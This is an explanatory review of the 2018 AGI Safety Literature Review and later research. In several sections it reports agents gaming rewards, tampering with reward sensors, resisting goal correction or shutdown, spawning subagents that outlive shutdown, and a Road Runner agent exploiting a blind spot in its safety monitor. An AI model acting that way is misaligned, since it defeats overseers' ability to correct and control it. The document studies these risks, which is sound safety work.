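# "AGI Safety Literature Review" by Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter (2018)

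## The survey and the picture of AGI behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or outperforms people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, whereas a chess program or an image classifier handles only one. AGI safety is the study of how such a system might cause harm and what its designers could do about it. *AGI Safety Literature Review*, by Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University, surveys the field as of spring 2018. It appeared in the survey track of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), on pages 5441 to 5449 of the proceedings. A longer version appeared on the preprint server arXiv in May, two months before the conference in Stockholm.

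Everitt, Lea and Hutter said they wanted to provide an accessible, current collection of references for newcomers to the field and for AI researchers who knew little about it. They begin with ways of thinking about AGI, which nobody had yet designed, and then discuss forecasts of when it might arrive and what would happen then. Next they cover the safety problems that researchers had identified, designs that might solve them, and public policy.

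The two versions share a title but differ in content. In the proceedings, Everitt and colleagues print only part of the bibliography and send readers to the longer version for the rest, which is awkward for a paper meant to collect references. The longer version also covers several topics missing from the nine-page proceedings version: which moral theory an AGI should follow, designs modelled on the human brain, decision theory for agents that are part of their surroundings, and ways to confine a system ("boxing") or fit it with tripwires that stop it. The longer version still contains the words "this chapter", most likely because Everitt was also preparing it for his doctoral thesis of the same year.

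Everitt wrote that thesis under Hutter, and Everitt (2022) describes it as the first to deal entirely with AGI safety. He had joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, by June 2018, and was later a core contributor to its *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Hutter brought the theory, having devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, and developed a formal definition of intelligence with Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. The university's catalogue entry for the review lists all three authors in its College of Engineering and Computer Science, but Lea's background was in law. He has two law degrees and has worked as a trade mark consultant, according to the legal site Family Law, and the World Economic Forum's *Gary Lea* page lists him as a visiting researcher in AI regulation at the university. He presumably wrote the review's pages on public policy.

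### Agents, rewards and a measure of intelligence

The survey mostly treats AGI as an agent, a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it. At each time step, the agent acts and receives a percept. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), a technical report from the month after the survey, splits the percept into an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action based on everything it has seen and done so far. A policy's value in an environment is the average total reward it earns there, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

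Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent to follow high-value policies. The designers write a reward function, which assigns reward to what happens, or let the system learn one. Most of the problems in the survey arise because the agent pursues whatever that function rewards, whether or not the designers intended it.

Legg and Hutter built their definition of intelligence on the same parts. Informally, intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Formally, the intelligence of a policy π is

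Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the value the policy achieves in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more.

Suppose only two environments existed, a simple one with a 3-bit program and a richer one with a 5-bit program. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that achieves 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the richer one scores 0.9/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.116. A generalist that achieves 0.7 and 0.9 scores 0.7/8 + 0.9/32, which is the same total. The generalist's gain of 0.8 in the richer environment only offsets its loss of 0.2 in the simple one.

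The measure is attractive because it applies to people and machines alike. But program length depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts every K by at most a fixed number of bits, yet in the example a shift of one bit in one environment is enough to break the tie. Also, no algorithm can compute K in general, so nobody can use Legg and Hutter's definition to test an actual machine.

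### AIXI

AIXI is the agent that would get the top score. In one line, its policy is

π_AIXI = arg max_π Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

where "arg max" picks out the policy for which the sum is largest. The sum is the Legg–Hutter measure again, now used to choose a policy instead of grading one. At the start AIXI treats every computable environment ν as a live possibility and gives the simpler ones more weight. It works out how each possible policy would fare in each environment and follows the policy with the best weighted average. As percepts come in, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. In the toy example the simple world starts out four times as likely as the richer one. If the agent then sees something to which the simple world gave a probability of 1/8 and the richer world a probability of 1, the odds flip, and the richer world is now twice as likely.

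No computer could carry this out, so its use is theoretical. In their book chapter *Universal artificial intelligence*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) present AIXI as the optimal agent and argue that such a model lets researchers prove things about the motivations of AI systems before anyone builds them.

AIXI matters less to the survey than a reader would expect from its opening pages. It supplies the definition of intelligence, the setting for formal results on agents that modify themselves, and a few of the stranger problems and designs. Most of the rest comes from machine learning research that does not depend on AIXI, such as reward functions learned from human ratings of video clips, images altered to fool a classifier, and detectors that block catastrophic actions during training.

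The link between the ideal and practical systems is loose, as Everitt and Hutter admit in their technical report. They suggest that the possible settings of a neural network's parameters roughly correspond to AIXI's list of environments. They also expect agents to reason in a more Bayesian way as they become more intelligent, because any agent benefits from doing so. Still, they warn against drawing strong conclusions about real agents from Bayesian results. The warning seems right, since a network trained by small adjustments to its parameters may never come close to the kind of planning that AIXI does.

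### Is AGI likely enough to matter?

The survey's case for concern rests on four claims: AGI has a real chance of arriving, more intelligence brings more control over the environment, an agent's intelligence does not determine its goals, and most goals give an agent reasons to protect itself and gather resources.

Everitt, Lea and Hutter argue that AGI safety matters even if AGI is unlikely, just as a city may require earthquake-safe buildings where an earthquake is improbable. They think AGI has "more than a small probability", and support this with three surveys of experts. Seth Baum and two colleagues surveyed 21 people at a conference on AGI, whose median estimate for its arrival was 2045. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups and received 170 replies, with medians between 2040 and 2050. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine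 learning researchers, whose median estimate was 2061. Individual answers ranged from a few years away to never.

These surveys used different milestones. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is much harder to achieve, which may explain part of the gap in dates. When their survey was repeated in 2022, the median moved by two years, to 2059.

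For the survey's argument the disagreement over dates matters little. The latest of these medians would still justify the equivalent of a building code.

### From intelligence to control

Everitt and colleagues expect that when two agents with conflicting goals share an environment and one is much more intelligent by the Legg–Hutter measure, the more intelligent one will typically get its way. They conclude that AGIs whose goals differ from ours will at some point achieve those goals at our expense.

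The inference has a gap because the measure averages over all computable environments, while control concerns only one of them, the world we live in. An agent could score highly in many simple worlds and still be clumsy in this one. The word "typically" has to cover that case, as well as the advantages people start with, such as owning the power stations.

How much control an AGI gains also depends on how far it surpasses human intelligence. The worry is an intelligence explosion, in which an AGI improves itself, the improved version is better at finding further improvements, and the process speeds up. The survey covers several reasons the computer scientist Toby Walsh has given for doubting this. Growth that looks explosive on one scale may look steady on another, and nobody has settled how to measure intelligence. Faster thinking alone doesn't guarantee greater ability, since a dog that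 thinks faster would still lose to a decent human chess player. The human level isn't obviously a special threshold. And self-improvement may run into diminishing returns, physical limits or problems that are inherently hard to compute.

The survey's replies vary in quality. Bostrom argues that an AGI might think up to a million times faster than a person and so do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. That speed would make an AGI very hard to control, even without the explosion, but it does little to answer Walsh's point about hard problems. If the computation a problem requires doubles with each added element, a millionfold speed-up allows only about twenty more elements. In response to the faster-dog objection, the survey cites Kaj Sotala's argument that an AGI could also have better mental representations. This at least addresses the objection, because it concerns the quality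 of thinking as well as its speed. On the human threshold, the physicist Max Tegmark replies that people can redesign only their knowledge and skills, while an AGI could also redesign its hardware. That gives some reason to expect faster development once machines can do the designing.

Everitt and colleagues call Walsh's arguments "far from conclusive" but don't claim there is a consensus for the opposing view. They consider it "a distinct possibility" that AGI will arrive within a few decades and quickly overtake people.

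### Goals, and what follows from having one

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that essentially any level of intelligence can be combined with any type of goal. On this view, an AGI built to make paperclips would not decide that paperclips are pointless and take up art instead. Everitt, Lea and Hutter trace the idea to David Hume, who held that reason serves the passions and can never produce a passion by itself.

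For AIXI, the orthogonality thesis is true almost by construction, since the formula works with any reward function. It shows less about trained systems, because a brilliant paperclip-maker can be possible without being a likely product of any particular training method. A system that learns from human writing and human ratings may pick up a good deal of what people care about. Everitt and colleagues claim more than possibility when they write that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter". Even if a smart enough system would understand human ethics, as a critic might argue, Hume's point still applies, because understanding what people value is different from valuing it. So designers have to supply the goals somehow. The orthogonality thesis cannot settle whether they will succeed, because that depends on training.

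Bostrom and the researcher Steve Omohundro argued that agents with very different final goals will share many intermediate ones, a claim known as instrumental convergence. If they are right, we can predict something about how AGIs will behave even if AGIs could have any goal at all. For example, a machine can't make paperclips or compute digits of π after someone has switched it off, so either goal gives it a reason to stay on. Almost any goal also gives an agent a reason to keep that goal, improve itself and acquire resources.

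The survey notes exceptions. An agent that deals with other agents may do better by changing its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then trade with it. The longer version adds a case from work by Jarryd Martin and colleagues on AIXI, where death counts as a reward of 0 from then on. An agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 therefore has nothing to gain by dying. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, so that they lie between −1 and 0, the same agent does best by dying as soon as possible. The survey offers this as a possible tripwire, since such a system might destroy itself once it was clever enough to see how. It also means that self-preservation depends on the reward scale, and that a claim about "most goals" is a claim about the goals designers are likely to choose.

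### AI without an agent

K. Eric Drexler, a researcher then at Oxford, objected to the premise that AGI must be an agent with a goal. In his view, AI tools could take over more and more of AI research and development until the process as a whole was superhumanly intelligent, even though no part of it was an agent. A translation service could become better than any human translator without making plans about the world. Much of the argument about self-preservation and resources assumes long-range plans, so it would not apply to systems that don't make them.

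In reply, the survey cites Bostrom and the writer Gwern Branwen, who argue that an AI is more useful the more tasks people hand to it, so competing organisations will find it hard to stop at tools. Narrow tools might also behave like an agent when combined, even if none of them does alone. The commercial prediction has held up well, since AI companies now sell agents that carry out long software tasks with little supervision. Drexler was also partly right, because those companies use AI heavily in their own research. His proposal is still useful as design advice, but it is a weak forecast of what competing firms will build.

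### An agent inside its world

AIXI makes two assumptions that no real machine satisfies, and Everitt, Lea and Hutter acknowledge both. The first comes from probability theory, which assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A perfect Bayesian would never need to bet on the 50th digit of π because it would already know it, but a real system has to act before it has finished calculating. The survey points to logical induction, a theory by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues that gives sensible probabilities to mathematical statements a reasoner has not yet proved or refuted. The theory also avoids some of the paradoxes, related to Gödel's theorems, that arise when an agent reasons about improved versions of itself.

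The other assumption is that the agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. A robot is part of its environment, and other things in it can damage or modify the robot. An agent whose model of the world leaves out its own hardware has no clear reason to protect that hardware. AIXI, taken literally, therefore gives poor support to the concern that AGIs will resist being switched off, since that argument depends on the agent knowing it is part of the world.

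In their technical report, Everitt and Hutter let the agent's policy change over time. The policy at the next step depends on the current policy, the state of the world and the agent's action. An agent can then judge a plan in two ways. It can assume that it will follow its chosen policy forever, as AIXI does, or it can allow for the chance that its action will change the policy and consider what the changed agent would do. Suppose a robot could press a button that rewrites its software. If it makes AIXI's assumption, it ignores the rewriting and considers only the button's other effects. If it allows for the change, it also considers everything its rewritten successor would do, and so may have a strong reason not to press the button. Once the environment can change the agent, the agent's actions can also affect its own reward function, which makes reward tampering possible.

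## The safety problems, designs and public policy it mapped

By 2018 several groups had published lists of the AGI safety problems they wanted solved, often using different names for much the same problem. Everitt and colleagues drew a diagram connecting these lists. It covers six agendas from five organisations, plus three groups, including the authors' own university, whose agendas they inferred from recent papers.

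| Group | Problems in the diagram |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit | validity, control, verification, security |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit: agenda on mathematical foundations | value specification, error tolerance, reliability |
| MIRI: agenda on machine learning | noticing ambiguity, imitating people, informed oversight, goals that generalise, cautious concepts, measuring impact, optimising mildly, instrumental incentives |
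| OpenAI and co-authors | safe exploration, reward corruption, scalable oversight, distributional shift, negative side effects |
| DeepMind | reward gaming, side effects, distributional shift, safe exploration, self-modification, interruptibility, adversaries, behaviour when the supervisor is absent |
| University of California, Berkeley | continual, shared and adversarial learning; robust and explainable decisions; secure enclaves; AI architectures |
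| Australian National University | reward or data corruption, corrigibility, self-modification, decision theory |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, at Berkeley | reward learning, corrigibility |
| Future of Humanity Institute, at Oxford | reward learning, interruptibility, data corruption, side effects, oracles, distillation, safe exploration |

Some names match exactly. OpenAI and DeepMind both list distributional shift, for example, which happens when a system meets situations unlike those it trained on. Other problems overlap under different names. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the agenda that the diagram credits to OpenAI and co-authors, used the term "reward hacking". The diagram changes this to "reward corruption", and it overlaps with DeepMind's "reward gaming".

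The diagram shows which problems are related but not which ones to solve first. Someone asked for a graph showing that order in the only comment on a forum post linking to the survey.

### Seven clusters and some stranger problems

Everitt, Lea and Hutter sort the problems into seven clusters. Value specification, which gets the most space, is the problem of giving a system the goals its designers intend. The survey gives the example of a boat-racing agent that went in circles and crashed into obstacles instead of winning the race, because its reward function was subtly wrong. Reliability concerns whether an agent keeps pursuing the goals it was designed with. For example, an agent that rewrites its own code to run faster might accidentally damage its reward function. Corrigibility is an agent's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. An operator who finds a mistake in a corrigible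 robot's instructions can stop the robot and fix the mistake.

Security covers attacks, such as small changes to an image that make a classifier badly mislabel it. Guy Katz and colleagues could prove how certain neural networks would behave, which the survey calls a breakthrough, though the networks had only 300 nodes in eight layers. Safe learning means avoiding fatal mistakes during training. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Intelligibility means that people can understand why a system makes its decisions. DeepMind's Psychlab, for instance, ran psychology tests on game-playing agents, and the results led to a simple improvement in one agent.

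The last cluster, societal consequences, includes legal, economic, political and military effects, such as new types of warfare. Everitt and colleagues say only FLI's agenda is broad enough to cover it, but the cluster is missing from the diagram because FLI's four entries there are all technical.

The survey also lists problems that had received less attention. An AGI might create subagents, such as copies of itself on other machines, which would keep running after someone shut down the original. Copies that act in parallel can learn faster by pooling their experience, but it becomes unclear what counts as the agent. Another problem is that AIXI unrealistically separates the agent from its world. The longer version adds agents that reason about their own reasoning. Such agents can run into paradoxes or come to prefer different principles for choosing actions than they started with.

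One of the problems, malign belief distributions, comes from Paul Christiano. Some of the short programs that AIXI favours describe whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in one of them. If these beings worked out that someone was basing decisions on AIXI's predictions, they could make their universe yield accurate predictions for a while and then misleading ones when it mattered. Everitt and colleagues say it is unclear how much this would affect any practical agent. They include such problems because they think designers should guard against anything that isn't guaranteed to go right. They also warn that the biggest safety problem may be one nobody has thought of.

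### Learning a reward from comparisons

Of all the designs in the survey, learning a reward function from human comparisons has since been the most widely used. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train agents on tasks where people recognise good behaviour but can't easily write a reward function for it. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns a reward function that fits these choices, and the agent trains to earn high reward from it while the person keeps comparing new clips.

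The method assumes that the chance of a person preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the network assigns to the clips. If R₁ is higher than R₂ by 2, the formula gives an 88% chance that the person picks clip 1. Training adjusts the network until the choices people actually made become as likely as possible. Because people sometimes slip, the method also assumes that one answer in ten is random.

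On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, and in Qbert the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues also found that the feedback has to continue throughout training. When they collected it only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. This finding supports Everitt, Lea and Hutter's preference for learning the reward function interactively.

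Developers have since applied the method to language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, credit it with a central role in making these models respond to instructions. They also point out that people often favour flattering or persuasive answers over true ones, so a model can earn more reward by pleasing them than by being accurate. Everitt and colleagues had warned that a learned reward function can't be better than its data.

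For mathematics and code, an automatic check can replace the human judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the two methods as complementary, since automatic checks are less noisy than human judgments but usually capture only a narrow part of what makes an answer good. Automatic checks don't solve the problem of value specification. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, credits rewards based on such checks with much of the success of models that reason at length, but notes that the same training has drawn attention to reward hacking.

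### Debate between two systems

Human comparisons help only if people can tell which behaviour is better. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which came out in the same month as the longer version of the survey, proposed a remedy. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides which said the most useful true things. Each system is trained to win. If one recommends a holiday in Bali, the other can point out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first can reply that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

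A mathematical example shows how a weak judge could settle a hard question. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below about a million, and how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too. Bob picks a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and test whether that number is prime.

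Irving and colleagues generalised this with a result from complexity theory. A judge limited to quick calculations can check answers to problems in the class NP, where a correct answer comes with a short proof. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is believed to be a much larger class. PSPACE covers everything a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. They called this only an analogy, since real debaters aren't perfect and human judges aren't algorithms.

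The one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits, with a simple classifier as the judge instead of a person. Two agents argued over which digit an image showed by revealing single pixels to the classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. In 2018, debate was an interesting idea with almost no evidence that it would help human judges.

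In the original version of debate, an honest debater might need an impossible amount of computation to defend a true answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) improved on this with protocols in which an honest debater can win with a feasible amount, even against a dishonest opponent with far more computing power.

Researchers have also run debates in ordinary language, often comparing them with "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments by teams led by Michael (2023), Khan (2024) and Kenton (2024), in which judges were more accurate with debate than with a consultant that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy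 from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no improvement. AI judges showed no consistent benefit from debate. In one setting, it helped GPT-5.2 and seemed to hurt Claude Sonnet 4, though the drop for Claude could be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues tested the central claim more directly, with 369 people judging debates about detective stories. They rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, such as by adding jargon or making them longer. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side accused the real culprit. They kept only the rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may matter less. They also manipulated only one side at a time. If both debaters learned the same tricks, the effects might partly cancel out, but training would still reward style.

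Another concern is the gap in skill between an overseer and the system it oversees. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four ways for weaker systems to oversee stronger ones. Debate did best at a given gap, but all four methods worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger. Debate looks useful today but is unproven for overseeing AGI.

### Blocking catastrophic actions

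An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns that an action is disastrous by trying it. The survey puts the number of catastrophic mistakes during training at around a million, citing *Trial without Error* by Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017). They remarked that Atari agents may die millions of times, but in their experiments they measured more than ten thousand catastrophes in each of three games.

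In the remedy Saunders and colleagues propose, a person first watches every frame, replaces any catastrophic action with a safe one and penalizes the agent. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained to imitate the person's decisions, takes over.

In Pong and Space Invaders, where the chosen catastrophes were simple, the Blocker prevented all of them. In Road Runner, it cut deaths on the first level from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Agents that received large penalties but no blocking kept causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because they periodically forgot how bad the forbidden action was and had to relearn it.

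An earlier version of the Blocker failed in Road Runner, where the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the easy first level. After 16 million frames, the agent got past the Blocker by going to the top right corner of the screen and waiting for the Coyote to kill it there. The Blocker apparently failed to recognise danger in such an unusual position. This failure matters well beyond Atari because training to maximise reward led the agent to exploit a weakness in its monitor, even though nobody had designed it to look for one.

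Human labour was the other obstacle. The time a person must spend equals the seconds per observation, times the observations per catastrophe, times the catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. In Pong that was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. Collecting these examples takes longer when the agent is already safer. An agent that had learned to avoid most catastrophes would attempt one only about every 100,000 observations, which raises the total to about 110 days.

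Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, includes related ideas. It mentions "shields" that check an AI system's actions, and recommends layered monitoring, where a system that uses little compute passes suspicious cases to a more capable one. It also cautions against training a system on its monitor's verdicts, a danger the Road Runner agent had already illustrated, because the system could learn to hide bad behaviour.

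### Public policy then and now

Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2018 that one could say "public policy on AGI does not exist". Government policies on AI as a whole consisted mostly of research funding and early discussion of ethical and legal questions. The European Union and its industry partners, for example, had committed more than €3 billion to AI and robotics research but had not yet drafted an overarching framework. China had announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and talk of an arms race was growing.

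Some experts called for a global regulator, while others feared that regulation would mean losing the benefits of AI. Seth Baum worried that rules imposed from outside would make researchers look for ways around them. He preferred measures that make researchers want to build safe AI, with or without regulation. His suggestions included pressure from customers who need safe systems, such as car makers and the military, and conferences that promote safety as a norm. He also thought that researchers who publicly committed to safety might come to believe in it, especially if others reminded them when they fell short.

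The survey also reports a finding by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that sharing information between teams can make an AGI race more dangerous, even though openness usually helps safety. A team that learns a rival is just ahead has more to gain from cutting precautions to catch up than a team that doesn't know where it stands.

The claim that there is no public policy on AGI is out of date. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the most advanced models. That month, the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models until July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

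The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is closer to what Baum had in mind. Six countries and ten companies signed it in November 2026 (The Next Web, November 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). They promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the commitment leaves out some of the most important competitors. The alerts needn't conflict with Armstrong's result, because a warning about a failure can help others avoid it without revealing how close a company is to AGI.

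### How good was the map?

A 2014 survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy had covered proposals for societal action, for confining AGI from outside and for making it safe by design. Machine learning had advanced by 2018, and Everitt and colleagues added the new experiments and research agendas.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is narrower and more practical. Amodei and colleagues chose five problems and grouped them by cause: the designers chose the wrong objective, the right objective was impractical to check often, or the system behaved badly while learning. They suggested experiments for each problem and argued that researchers could study accidents without invoking superintelligence. The forum commenter also asked how the survey improved on this paper. The survey covers far more, including the mathematics of ideal agents and public policy, but is less useful for choosing an experiment.

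The 2025 Google DeepMind plan shows how priorities have changed. It divides the risks into misuse by people, misalignment, unintentional mistakes by AI systems, and structural risks that no single actor causes, and it concentrates on the first two. Misuse has no cluster of its own in the survey, where security mainly means protecting the AI system from attackers. The plan leaves governance and structural risks out of scope and treats the mathematical foundations of agency as a longer-term bet. The survey remains useful for seeing how these subjects fit together. The plan cites it first among five earlier reviews, but Everitt was on the plan's team, so the citation is weak evidence of the survey's wider influence.

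In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues count the survey among the field's landmark research but criticise the literature for tying each risk to a particular type of system. Researchers usually studied interruption, for example, in reinforcement learning agents. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues would instead start from the features that create danger. A system that runs for a long time without a reset has more opportunity to drift from its design, whatever algorithm it uses. The criticism fits the survey well because most of its designs assume a reward-maximising agent.

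It also helps explain the survey's largest omission, language models. Everitt and colleagues called reinforcement learning the most promising framework for building AGI and mentioned networks that process text only as things to interpret. They cited David Jilk's argument that AGI would need a command of concepts and language, and that progress towards this could signal that AGI was near. But they didn't consider that a system might acquire broad abilities by learning to predict text. Few people expected this in the spring of 2018. Irving and colleagues at OpenAI described open-ended dialogue systems as still far from human performance. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, the 2026 survey, is entirely about such general-purpose models.

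The other omission is harder to excuse. The survey covers whether designers can specify the right goals and whether an agent will keep them, but it has little on whether training will produce those goals. On 14 May 2018, eight days before the date on the longer version, Shah (2018), in *The Alignment Newsletter #6*, summarised a discussion of "daemons". These are parts of a trained system that become agents with goals of their own, and they could cause a catastrophe even if the reward function captured human values perfectly. Shah thought them unlikely in the neural networks of the time but possible in larger ones, and noted that most existing research wouldn't solve the problem.

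The survey came close to the idea in discussing malign belief distributions, where a good predictor also ends up containing agents with their own aims. But it applied that worry to an ideal reasoner, not to the trained networks people were building. A simpler version of the problem involves no hidden agent. If every maze in training has a green exit, an agent rewarded for reaching the exit may learn to seek green things instead. In a maze with a blue exit, it would then skilfully pursue the wrong goal. Researchers now call this goal misgeneralization, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats it as a serious obstacle to arguing that a system must be safe because its training rewarded the right behaviour.

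## Incentives to tamper with reward and to resist correction

An agent can earn reward that its designers never meant to give it, and the remedy depends on how it does so. The boat-racing agent gamed its reward by circling, which scored about 20% more than winning the race would have, without changing how the game counted points. In reward tampering, the agent influences the process that produces the reward. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a program. A bug also lets it type a command that rewrites its own goal, so it gives every situation the top score and no longer needs to win.

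Reward corruption covers gaming, tampering and any other mismatch between the reward an agent receives and the reward its designers intended. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The first time, this is an accident, not gaming or tampering. If the robot keeps going back to the shower to short-circuit the sensor, it is tampering.

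Africa and Ting (2025) explain in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* why it matters whether a system games its reward function or tampers with its reward. Designers can fix a gamed reward function by writing a better one, but they need a system that can't control its own reward to prevent tampering.

### Why a capable agent might tamper

The argument that an agent has an incentive to tamper with its reward has three premises: the agent maximises the reward it actually receives, it can influence the source of that reward, and it foresees the gain. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates the reward that the environment produces from the reward that the agent observes. The two are equal when the sensor works. A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the observed reward, which is always 1 if the agent alters its sensor to report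 1 whatever happens.

Suppose honest work yields an average reward of 0.6 per step and the altered sensor reports 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, honest work forever is worth 6 and tampering forever is worth 10. Doing one more step of honest work before tampering is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6, which is 0.4 less than tampering immediately. Africa and Ting prove that tampering yields more total discounted reward at any discount factor, provided that it is always available and always gives the maximum reward, and that honest work gives less.

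An agent can end up tampering even if it is unsure at the start that tampering is possible. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) recounts an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent change what it observes. As the agent explores, it can become almost certain that the box exists, and it then expects more reward from using the box than from doing anything else.

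*AIXIjs* (2017), a set of browser demonstrations of AIXI-like agents, includes a small gridworld that illustrates this. If the agent steps on one particular tile, it can alter its sensors so that every later reward equals the largest whole number JavaScript handles safely, about 9 × 10¹⁵. This is far more than it can get elsewhere in the grid, so a reward maximiser that knows about the tile should go straight to it. The demonstration makes the logic clear but is weak evidence about real systems, because its designers built in all three premises, including reward as the agent's objective and a way to tamper within its reach.

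### When an agent would protect its goals

The chess agent could also have refused to type the command. Suppose it wins 80% of its games now and would win 10% after rewriting its goal, because it would no longer care about winning. If it evaluates the future by the goal it will have then, rewriting raises its score from 0.8 to 1 per game, so it types the command. If it uses its present goal, rewriting lowers its score from 0.8 to 0.1, so it refuses. Omohundro's argument that agents preserve their goals assumes that they evaluate the future by their present goals.

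Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved theorems about this for three kinds of agent. A "hedonistic" agent judges outcomes by its future goal, so it will rewrite that goal to make every outcome count as perfect. An "ignorant" agent judges them by its present goal but, like AIXI, overlooks changes to its own policy, so it might rewrite itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its present goal but takes such changes into account, and every optimal policy for it makes only harmless changes to itself. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself.

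In their survey, Everitt, Lea and Hutter list three assumptions behind the result, and common reinforcement learning methods break each of them.

- The agent must have a model of the world and judge possible futures by its current reward function. Model-free agents break this assumption because they simply learn which actions have led to more reward.
- It must predict how changing itself would affect its later choices. Off-policy methods such as Q-learning break this one, since they estimate the value of an action as if the agent will always act optimally afterwards.
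- The reward function must not itself favour the change. A reward function that the agent is still learning may break this assumption, because the agent might steer the learning towards a goal that is easier to satisfy.

The theorem also leaves a large gap, because it covers changes to the agent's goal but not to the information the goal depends on. A realistic chess agent won't rewrite its desire to win, but it might alter the chess program to report a win.

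Where the theorem holds, protection against tampering can also make an agent harder to correct. If the designers gave the agent the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to fix that goal. An agent designed to keep learning its goal may prefer to stop learning, because stopping would better serve its present goal.

### What an agent can learn from corrupt reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues asked whether an agent could do what its designers want when some of its rewards are false. In their model, each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C turns this into the reward the agent observes:

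observed reward in s = C(s, R(s))

In the shower, for example, C returns 1 whatever the true reward is. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than an agent that knows everything about its environment.

Their first, negative result is that if any true reward function and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the greatest worst-case regret any agent could have. To see why, suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Both readings may be accurate, or both may be reversed, in which case its designers want it in the kitchen. The robot sees the same numbers either way, so any plan that does well in one case does equally badly in the other.

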